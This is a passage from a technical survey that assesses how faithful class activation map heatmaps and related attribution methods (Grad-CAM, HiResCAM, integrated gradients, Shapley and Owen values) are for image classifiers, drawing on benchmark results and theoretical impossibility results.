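However, the size of this gain is suspicious. The ReST map is a mixture of the other two and nearly equals the logit map when the network is confident, yet its average brightness was 39%, against 28% and 29% for the others. A mixture of two similar maps should not normally be so much brighter than both, so some other setting may have differed between the runs. The extra brightness would also help explain the lower average drop. On the combined score, which penalises bright maps, ReST did slightly worse than the logit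 map (77.1 against 77.8).

### Different weights, same probabilities

Explaining the logit has another difficulty, which Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, trace to the softmax function. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. One can therefore add a constant to one channel's weights for all the classes without affecting a single prediction. The heatmap does change. In the example, adding a constant to channel 1's weights for both "train" and "bus" has this effect:

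| Added constant | Logits of "train" and "bus" | Probability of "train" | Top left cell | Each other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | 88% | 17 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 88% | 9 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 and −1 | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 and −3 | 88% | −7 | 1 |

With a constant of −1, the bright spot disappears. With −2, that cell's value is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and it becomes the only dark cell. With a constant of 1, the map happens to match the one from the channels' Shapley values. Four networks that give the same probabilities for every picture can have four different CAM heatmaps, each of which satisfies completeness for its own network's logit.

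Oh and Noh go too far in presenting this as a flaw of all softmax-based CAM explanations. In every row, the difference between the maps for "train" and "bus" is 8 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, so a map that explains the probability does not change.

Training also limits the problem. For each channel, the gradients of the usual softmax loss sum to zero over the classes, so they never change the channel's average weight. This average keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training also penalises large weights, as is common. The logit map is then close to the map for the class minus the average map for all classes, which is a reasonable thing to look at.

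The remedy that Oh and Noh propose is a second head:

1. Copy the structure of the network's head, but start with new weights.
2. Replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, a function that turns one logit into a probability without reference to the others.
3. Train only this new head to answer yes or no for each class, and leave the rest of the network as it was.
4. Let the old head predict the class, and take the heatmap's coefficients from the new one, with negative coefficients set to zero.

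A common shift in the logits now changes the outputs, so training determines the weights more fully. The researchers tested the new head on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. These are some of the average drops, in percent:

| Network and pictures | Method | Original head | Sigmoid head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cars | Grad-CAM | 29.53 | 3.66 |
| ResNet-50, cars | LayerCAM | 22.64 | 3.66 |
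| ResNet-50, birds | Grad-CAM | 46.38 | 19.07 |
| ResNet-50, birds | LayerCAM | 43.69 | 19.07 |
| VGG-16, birds | LayerCAM | 37.19 | 41.58 |
| VGG-16, cars | CAM | 31.45 | 43.58 |

The gains on ResNet-50 are far larger than any difference between the rules. Some of the improvement must come from discarding negative coefficients, which also produced most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage. On a pooled linear head, LayerCAM is the same as Grad-CAM without the negative coefficients, so their difference on the original head in the table gives a rough estimate of the effect of this step. By that estimate, it accounts for about 7 of the 26 points on cars and 3 of the 27 on birds, and most of the gain comes from the new head.

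Most of the failures are on VGG-16. Oh and Noh mention minor reversals for Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, but not the largest reversal, CAM's 12-point loss on cars. Localisation results are also mixed. For Grad-CAM, the share of ImageNet pictures with both the right class and a well-placed box rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16, but fell by slightly less than a point on ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. With plain CAM, the share rose on all three networks, though by only 0.01 points on VGG-16.

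Even the good results may not be faithful, because the sigmoid head did not make the prediction. If the original head recognises a sports car partly by the racetrack, but the new head learns to rely on the car alone, the heatmap will mark only the car and so describe a different classifier that shares the same activation maps.

### Brightness, and the channels that count

The last step of the recipe, normalisation, receives even less attention than the choice of score. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, describe a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs with 99% accuracy. Its heatmap for "dog" was nonetheless brighter on a picture of a cat than on a picture of a dog, because each map had its own scale. They replaced this with one scale for the whole dataset and kept the negative values. Then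 they measured how well a map's total brightness correlates with the logit from picture to picture:

| Coefficients | ImageNet, separate scales | ImageNet, common scale | Handwritten digits, separate scales | Handwritten digits, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.892 | 0.999 | −0.678 | −0.811 |
| HiResCAM's rule | 0.891 | 0.999 | 0.545 | 0.999 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.892 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.998 |
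| Grad-CAM++ | 0.048 | 0.651 | 0.019 | 0.029 |

On ImageNet the first three rules are interchangeable, and only the scale makes a difference. The near-perfect correlations are largely expected, since on a pooled linear head the unscaled map adds up to the logit minus the bias. On the digits the rule matters more than the scale. With that classifier, which uses self-attention, Grad-CAM's maps became dimmer as the logit rose. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to averaging gradients over the grid, which does not suit pictures where the digit is nearly always in the middle.

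To test how many channels a network needs, they also ranked the channels by their average contribution to each class and blocked all but the top ones. The ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell only from 70.6% to 68.9% when it kept the top quarter of its channels, but was 3.4% with only the other three quarters. For cats and dogs, accuracy was 96.2% with 5% of the channels, compared with 98.5% for the full network. An ultrasound classifier's accuracy fell more, from 76.4% to 64.2%, with 5% of its channels.

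The heatmaps were similarly robust. Setting three quarters of the coefficients to zero on ImageNet raised the average drop by only 2.4% of its original value, averaged over four rules. Two rules can therefore give most channels different coefficients and still produce similar heatmaps, as long as they give similar coefficients to the few hundred or few dozen channels that the prediction depends on.

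## Whether heatmaps mark regions the model does not use

Researchers can test heatmaps by building a network that cannot use a particular region of the image. If a heatmap highlights that region, it is wrong, regardless of how the network uses the rest of the image. This test is useful because nobody can mark by hand the regions that an ordinary network relies on.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

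Taimeskhanov and colleagues begin with a small network that nobody has trained. It has one convolutional layer with *V* filters, a ReLU, a max-pooling step and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, so that half cannot affect the logit, and draw all the other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. They prove that with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell is at least

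( (V − 20) / √V ) · √( h′w′ / 16π ) · ( τ² / hw ) · ‖m‖

Here *h* by *w* is the size of the activation maps, *h*′ by *w*′ is their size after max pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the pixels that a filter covers at that cell. The bound is positive wherever the picture is not black, including in the half that the network does not use.

The proof starts with the Grad-CAM coefficient of a channel, which is proportional to the sum of the channel's weights in the linear layer and is therefore a random number with mean zero. Multiplying these coefficients by the activations at one cell and summing over the channels gives another random number with mean zero. The final ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which makes the mean positive.

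At any given cell in the blind half, about 50% of such random networks would produce a dark spot and the rest a bright one. The same is true of the visible half, where the map of an untrained network is also noise. The threshold of 20 filters comes from a rough inequality in the proof, but the exact average is positive even with one filter.

The theorem has little bearing on trained networks because its proof requires the linear weights to be independent of the activations, and training normally adapts the weights to the activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but because of this limitation they also trained a realistic network.

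This network is a VGG-16 without its last max-pooling layer, which leaves a 14 by 14 grid of cells before the first fully connected layer. The researchers fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero and trained the remaining weights on ImageNet. The cells in the top five rows also respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the network's output. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network with no weights fixed at zero.

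The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each with one picture per kind of animal. In the first set, the top 170 rows of each picture come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. The pictures in the second set come from an image generator prompted for photographs of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, and are cropped so that one animal is mostly in the invisible strip.

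The table shows the percentage of each heatmap's norm that falls in this strip. The norm is the square root of the sum of the map's squared values, so a uniform map would score about 49%, the square root of 54/224.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
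| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method with a single coefficient per channel highlighted the strip to some extent. Measuring the error by norm makes it look larger, since a map with 22.7% of its norm in the strip has only about 5% of its squared brightness there, compared with 24% for a uniform map. However, the score leaves out any brightness just above the strip, even though the head does not use nine of the grid's 14 rows.

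XGrad-CAM, whose coefficients are derived from axioms, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on both sets, though the results vary so much between pictures that the difference may be chance. In principle, XGrad-CAM has an advantage when a channel is active only in the blind rows. It gives that channel a coefficient of zero, as would Ablation-CAM or a Shapley value, whereas Grad-CAM averages in the gradients from the visible rows and can give it a large one. But these pictures show the same animal above and below, so many channels are probably active in both places. For those channels, even a coefficient that is right for the upper animal highlights the lower one too.

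Eigen-CAM does about as badly as a uniform map because it does not use the classifier's head. Opti-CAM's objective does not penalise highlighting an area that has no effect.

HiResCAM correctly leaves dark the grid cells that the head does not use. But the enlarged map is also blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, even though pixels in more than half of that area can affect the network's output. The map misses these pixels because enlarging it draws each cell's score at the cell's own position, not over all the pixels that influenced the cell.

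### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on networks without a blind area. They trained a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, both modified to end in one fully connected layer, on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, which show 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM is exact for networks that end this way, so its map can serve as the ground truth.

They measured the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the exact map as the square root of the summed squared differences. The average distance per class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both with the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance is necessarily zero because its map is compared with itself. The results confirm that Grad-CAM maps differ from the exact maps on ordinary photographs, but without a baseline, such as the distance for a random map, it is hard to tell whether 0.63 or even 3.03 is large.

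Grad-CAM outlined objects better than HiResCAM. After choosing the best brightness threshold for each method, network and class, Draelos and Carin computed the overlap between the bright region and the object's true outline, as a percentage of the area the two cover together. With the ResNet, the overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM, and with the DenseNet it was 29.4% and 28.9%. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM spreads the highlight beyond the places the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. They also take HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that the networks partly relied on the background, but a network that recognises a dog by its nose alone would also produce a low overlap.

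In a test of how people see the difference, crowd workers viewed 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, side by side and in random order, without being told the methods. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, giving 3,750 answers from 42 people.

| Question | Classes where more answers favoured Grad-CAM | Classes where more answers favoured HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Which highlight is bigger? | 16 | 3 |
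| Which is smoother or rounder? | 20 | 0 |
| Which is more focused on the object? | 18 | 2 |

The result on size was a tie for cows. The workers found the less faithful map more focused on the object for nearly every class. This is direct evidence that a plausible heatmap can be unfaithful, and that asking people which map looks better can favour the wrong method.

Draelos and Carin also give examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two findings in the lungs, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject a network that had used the right region. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

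### Grids of disconnected pictures

Another way to test a heatmap against a known answer is to put four pictures in a 2 by 2 grid and check whether the heatmap for a class highlights the picture of that class. In the usual version of this test, one network processes the whole grid, so the other three pictures can also influence the score. For example, if the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the score of the other, so a heatmap that highlights both dogs could be correct.

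Rao, Böhle and Schiele removed this ambiguity with a setting called DiFull, which they introduced in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) and used again in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). The convolutional layers process each of the four pictures separately, and each picture has its own head. Each class score therefore depends on only one picture, so any highlight on the other three is an error. They also put pictures of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

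In tests on seven convolutional networks, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted both copies of the class, although only one could affect the score. LayerCAM, integrated gradients and the plain product of gradient and input did not. Applied to the last activation maps, that product is the same as HiResCAM. Covering patches of the picture and measuring the change in the score also gave nearly perfect results, since covering a disconnected picture does not change the score. RISE was less reliable because its random masks often reveal parts of several pictures at once, so it attributes some of the score to disconnected parts.

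Integrated gradients, which is derived from axioms, passed, but so did LayerCAM and patch covering, which are rules of thumb. Whether a method is derived or heuristic therefore does not determine whether it passes. All the methods that failed by highlighting the second copy give each channel a single coefficient.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also passed, but Rao and colleagues showed that this success depends on how the network is written. They used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, which assigns relevance only to inputs that raise a neuron's sum. They then added two neurons that each sum the activations of the disconnected pictures, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The two cancel, so the network's scores do not change.

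Suppose the connected picture contributes 4 to a score and the two new neurons contribute 96 and −96, which leaves the score at 4. The rule leaves out the −96 and divides the relevance in proportion to 4 and 96, so 96% of it goes to pictures that cannot affect the score. Nobody would train such a network on purpose, but it shows that the rule does not prevent this error.

Rao and colleagues call their test a necessary but not sufficient condition. It does not check where the highlights fall within the correct picture, so a method could put all its brightness on a random corner of that picture and get a perfect score.

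### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, test heatmap highlights within an object. They invented 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Since the birds are computer models, they can remove a wing cleanly instead of covering it with a grey patch. They also removed parts from half of the training images, so that incomplete birds would not be unlike anything the network was trained on.

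A part's true importance is measured by how much the logit falls when that part is removed. Hesse and colleagues used this measure to test methods including Grad-CAM, a rule of thumb, and integrated gradients, which is derived from axioms. In the table, the second column of scores shows how well a method avoids highlighting parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. The third gives the rank correlation between a part's brightness and its importance, converted here from the published score. The fourth shows how often the map for a class favours the parts that belong to that class, where guessing would give 0.5.

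| Network and method | Overall score | Avoids unimportant parts | Correlation with importance | Distinguishes classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
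| Vision transformer, integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Integrated gradients scores clearly higher overall on two of the three networks. On VGG-16, the difference in overall scores is within the variation between runs, since retraining a network and repeating the test changed the overall score by up to 0.04. Grad-CAM ranked the parts better on VGG-16 and the transformer, but on the transformer it could not distinguish one class from another.

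Some of the gap is probably due to the coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps rather than to the axioms. The parts are small, so a highlight on the beak easily spills over onto the eyes. Hesse and colleagues suggest this as a reason why coarse methods often miss parts. The single coefficient per channel probably doesn't explain the gap on ResNet-50, because that network normally has the pooled head on which HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

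All the correlations are low, and Hesse and colleagues call this a weakness of every method they tested. The definition of importance may be part of the reason. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one may hardly change the logit, so both count as unimportant. The reference therefore has the same saturation problem as Ablation-CAM. A method based on Shapley values would divide the credit between the two parts and score lower as a result. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference treats the parts as if the network processed them separately.

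### From built networks to ordinary ones

One counterexample refutes the claim that a bright region must have influenced the score, but it does not establish how often the error occurs in the networks people use.

The built networks are a poor guide to many modern classifiers, which pool each activation map before a single linear layer. A head of this kind cannot ignore the bottom of the grid while using the top, so the error from averaging gradients cannot occur. Rao and colleagues had to replace this pooling with separate pooling for each picture. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the single linear layer in their theorem because, they say, this design has been dominant since ResNet, but a ResNet pools first and the network in the theorem does not.

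Even on a pooled network, enlarging the coarse map can still highlight pixels that the network did not use.

The results matter more for networks like VGG, whose heads have separate weights for each position. An ordinary VGG has no block of zero weights, so Grad-CAM will more often give a region the wrong amount of credit than highlight one that has no influence. Draelos and Carin trained their networks in the usual way and blocked nothing, so their photographs are the closest available test of that case.

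Heatmaps are probably most likely to mark unused regions when every image has the same layout, as in medical scans. A network without pooling can then learn to ignore a certain region, a behavior that Taimeskhanov and colleagues imposed by hand. Rao and colleagues also see their test as most relevant to models that learn to focus on a fixed part of the image.

The tests with the blind network and the disconnected grids are also one-sided, because they penalize a method for highlighting too much but not for leaving out regions the network used. An almost blank map could get a perfect score, and HiResCAM's map for the blind network was partway to blank.

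### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that works on ordinary networks. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it has learned. Their main procedure is:

1. Make a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the heatmap again.
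3. Continue downward, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly made from it, failed. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a network. This further weakens the human studies of Guided Grad-CAM by Selvaraju and colleagues.

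For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers included the signs of the scores when they compared the maps. The signs changed as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. Without the signs, the maps stayed similar, and people could still make out the bird in the picture. Each pixel's score is multiplied by the pixel's own value, which keeps the outline of the picture visible whatever the network does.

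Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure used. On structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that such similarity scores should not be used to rank methods. Several of them had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which tends to do badly on this test, but their objections do not depend on that. Their first objection is that noise gets excellent scores. They prove that if two maps are not negatively correlated, their expected structural similarity is lowest when they are unrelated, so a method that produces random speckle looks highly sensitive to the weights. This favours plain gradients, which resemble noise in deep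 networks.

Their second objection is that a network with random top layers still partly resembles the original. The lower layers respond strongly to the same parts of the picture, and large activations tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the smaller activations contribute more to a positive sum is at most about 3%. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that skip over layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and a method whose maps change more is not necessarily better.

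They accept the basic idea and recommend using the test only to decide whether a map responds to the weights at all. Even then, passing means little, because random noise generated from the network's weights would change completely with every new set of weights and explain nothing. Grad-CAM passed the original test, yet it highlighted the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use.

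A good saliency method can also fail a sanity check that compares its maps for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that ImageNet pictures usually show a single object in the centre. A random network may respond most strongly to that object, and a trained network may rely on it, so a good method could produce similar maps for both.

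Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the maps from a random network and a trained one ought to differ. In one task, each image joined two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph that came from a fixed group of five classes. A random network's maps highlighted both photographs. After training, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. They show this with example pictures, not an average over many images, and conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the methods.

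However, their result does not show that guided backpropagation is reliable. They compared a trained network with a completely random one, whereas Sixt and colleagues found that the method failed when only the later layers were random. Both results can be true if guided backpropagation reflects which features the early layers detect but not how the later layers use them to choose a class.

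## Whether axioms guarantee a faithful explanation

XGrad-CAM derives its coefficients from axioms, but its maps still highlighted the strip that the blind network could not use, about as much as Grad-CAM's did. XGrad-CAM satisfies its axioms only approximately, which could explain this result. Even satisfying them exactly would not guarantee a faithful map, however, because the axioms leave several decisions open.

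### What the Shapley theorem leaves open

According to the uniqueness theorem, only one division of a game's payoff satisfies the four Shapley axioms. To apply the theorem to a classifier, the researcher has to define the game by choosing who the players are, how to represent an absent player and which score to divide.

Changing the players or the score can change the map. When the players are channels, for example, the axioms don't prevent the map from highlighting locations that the head ignores.

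The definition of absence can even reverse the answer. Take an invented classifier that looks at a black bear on white snow. Write *x*₁ for the brightness of the bear, which is 0, and *x*₂ for the brightness of the snow, which is 1, and let

score = 4(1 − x₁) + 2x₂ = 6

An absent region takes the baseline's brightness.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Bear | Snow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
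| Mid-grey | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| White | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

These are all exact Shapley values, and integrated gradients gives the same numbers because the model is linear. Every row satisfies every axiom, and its values add up to 6 minus the baseline score. But all the credit goes to the snow with the black baseline and to the bear with the white one. Each row correctly explains how the picture differs from its baseline, but someone checking whether the classifier relies on snow could reach opposite conclusions depending on which baseline they used.

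### What complete and linear methods can fail to reveal

People often read attribution scores as predictions about what would happen if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from clinical trials, where researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival.

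Inferring a model's behavior from feature scores can provably fail for any method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

The problem appears in a model f with one feature, whose value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Completeness forces the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between 0 and 1.

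| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Slope near x = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rises to 3 at x = 0.5, then falls | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 − 2x | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The models in the first two rows have the same score, but increasing the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. The last two models are identical between 0.5 and 1, but their scores have opposite signs because they differ near the baseline.

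The general theorem concerns a user who has to tell two kinds of behaviour near the input apart, such as rising and falling, from the score alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each kind correctly, in the worst case over all possible models. With a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the score and flips a coin does equally well, with 50% for both.

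The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition. Linear models do not, and most methods give the right answer for them, so the theorem does not undermine CAM on a pooled linear head. It does apply to exact Shapley values for the channels of a sufficiently rich nonlinear head, so those values may not show whether slightly more activation in a channel would raise the logit.

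A worst-case result over all models may have little bearing on trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. They report that the sign of the score contradicts the slope at x = 1 for at least a quarter of these models. This holds if the baseline values average zero, a condition missing from their proposition. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

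They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested whether each explanation method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

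This is good evidence against reading such scores as local predictions. It is weaker evidence about heatmaps, because the features in the image tests were single pixels and people normally ask about regions. The tests also included no method that weights activation maps.

The way out that they offer is to state the question precisely and measure the answer directly. To find out whether a model uses a feature, one can try *n* random values near the current one and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature, the neighbourhood has width δ, and the smallest change that matters is ε, this test never raises a false alarm and has

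sensitivity = 1 − ( 1 − 2ε / (Lδ) )ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect a dependence 92% of the time. When ten features can change together, exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct measurement is therefore practical for a few well-chosen regions but not for every combination of pixels.

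### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) reaches a related conclusion by treating explanations as simplified copies of the model. It shows that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the network. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use for the fit and how they measure the error.

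Suppose someone wants to explain the output of f(x) = x² at x = 1, where x ranges from 0 to 2. The gradient gives the line 2x − 1, which is almost exact near 1 but off by 1 at both ends of the range. The best single line for the whole range, 2x − 0.5, is never off by more than 0.5, but it is off by that much at x = 1.

Their "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the best simple model's largest error over the whole range. The proof finds the input where the explanation is most wrong and uses the line from the original input to that point as the new neighbourhood. If the model being explained is linear, the minimum error is zero, so the theorem imposes no limit.

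This result is weaker than the impossibility theorem because it shows only that an explanation fails somewhere. The explanation could still be excellent in the neighbourhood the user cares about.

Han and colleagues propose choosing explanation methods that recover the model exactly whenever it is simple enough. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient returns the weights. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP fail this test because they return each weight times its input. Under the same rule, Grad-CAM gives better channel coefficients than Shapley values do when the head is linear, because the heatmap itself multiplies each coefficient by the activation. However, weight times activation is the right score for a cell of the finished heatmap.

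One framework excludes Grad-CAM, grouping it with guided backpropagation among methods whose output does not depend on the model. This claim is too strong, since Grad-CAM's maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights.

Stronger assumptions about the model can make an explanation more informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers an explanation that gives a model's output and gradient at one point. If the model could be any polynomial, this explanation does not restrict its outputs at any finite set of other points, because some polynomial matches both the explanation and any outputs chosen at those points. If the gradients are bounded and change smoothly, the explanation narrows down what the model could be.

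### Building attributions from simple models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the usual axioms are too restrictive because, on nearly linear models, every method that satisfies them must give attributions close to the gradient times the difference from the baseline. They suggest extending this result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks. But as the smoothed network approaches the original, its curvature at the kinks grows without limit, and so does their bound on the gap between a method's attributions and that product. The gap can be large. For min(1, x) at x = 2, integrated gradients gave 1 and gradient times input gave 0.

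The alternative method builds explanations from box-shaped models. It keeps linearity and requires that a small change to the model cause only a small change in the explanation. By a classical theorem, any such attribution is a weighted combination of the model's outputs over all possible inputs, so deciding how to explain the box-shaped models amounts to choosing the weights.

Without the other axioms, the framework can score a feature the model ignores higher than one it uses. For example, if f(x, y) = x, both inputs range from 0 to 1, and each feature's score is the average output when only the other feature varies, then at x = 0.2 the score of *x* is 0.2, while *y*, which the model ignores, scores 0.5. Subtracting the model's average output would change the scores to −0.3 and 0. The framework allows this correction but doesn't require it. The argument for the framework also relies on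 derivations rather than tests on image classifiers.

The theorem behind GRALIS is similar. Fanale excludes standard Grad-CAM from it because of the final ReLU. If two models give a cell the values 2 and −1, the sum of the models gives it 1, but applying the ReLU to each map before adding them gives 2 + 0 = 2. The theorem covers Grad-CAM without the ReLU.

Meeting the theorem's conditions is not evidence of faithfulness, since even the rule that assigns all the credit to the first pixel meets them. GRALIS also has a bound on its numerical error, which shrinks as the program samples more groups of features and more points along each path. This bound limits how far the computed scores can be from the quantity GRALIS defines, but that quantity may still be the wrong one to compute.

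### Owen values: players in groups

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) proposes dividing the score among groups of pixels first, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. It uses the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another.

Suppose a classifier gives "telephone" a score of 6 if the image contains a hand and at least one of a phone's two halves, and 0 otherwise. The two halves play identical roles.

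| Method | Hand | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, no groups | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Owen value, two halves grouped | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Owen value, hand grouped with left half | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 6. Grouping the halves raises the phone's total from 2 to 3, but a grouping that cuts through the phone gives the right half nothing. The result therefore depends on how well the groups match the objects.

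O-Shap begins with regions enclosed by detected edges. It repeatedly merges neighbouring regions that the network scores similarly when each is shown alone, then computes Owen values over the resulting hierarchy. The merging is meant to ensure consistency, so that if the network recognises a class in a part, it also recognises it in the larger segment. The proof that merging achieves this assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which may not be true in a nonlinear network.

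The argument against the ordinary axioms has problems too. The null-player axiom gives zero only to a pixel that never changes the score in any combination. Zhou, Xiao and Weng say it wrongly gives zero to every pixel in a group whose pixels can stand in for one another, but each half of the phone does change the score in some combinations. They also cite Owen for a proof that the Owen value is unique, but their list of axioms leaves out symmetry between groups, which uniqueness requires. If every pixel is its own group, another method also satisfies their list, which is to add the pixels in one fixed order and credit each with the change it makes to the score.

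The tests of O-Shap mostly measure localisation. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures from 50 classes, O-Shap's overlap with the object outlines was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for SHAP. SHAP agreed clearly better with bounding boxes (0.61 against 0.47). O-Shap uses regions that follow edges, which match outlines more easily, so its better overlap is weak evidence that it reflects the network more faithfully.

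The grouping does save computation. Fifty separate features have 2⁵⁰ subsets to evaluate, whereas a hierarchy that splits them into 2, then 5, then 5 parts needs about 2¹² (4,096) evaluations.

### The least core: distracting context

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) question the averaging in Shapley values. A region may support a class when little else is visible but lower the class's score in the full image. They call such a region a contextual distractor.

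Their alternative, the least core, comes from the theory of stable agreements. It divides the full payoff so that no group receives much less than it could earn alone. Formally, it chooses amounts *x* that add up to the full payoff and satisfy

total of x over S ≥ payoff of S − ε, for every group S

with ε as small as possible.

In an invented example, a cat's head and body score 2 each alone and 9 together. A red marker scores 3 alone and adds 3 to either part, but it lowers the score of the whole cat from 9 to 6. The marker's Shapley value is (3 + 3 − 3)/3 = 1. In the least core, ε is 3 and the marker receives 0. The head and body share the full 6, and the least core allows any split in which each receives at least 2, so a program needs another rule to pick one.

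Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between the Shapley value and the least core for a distractor whose average effect never increases as more of the picture becomes visible. The gap must be positive if the effect falls steeply enough relative to ε.

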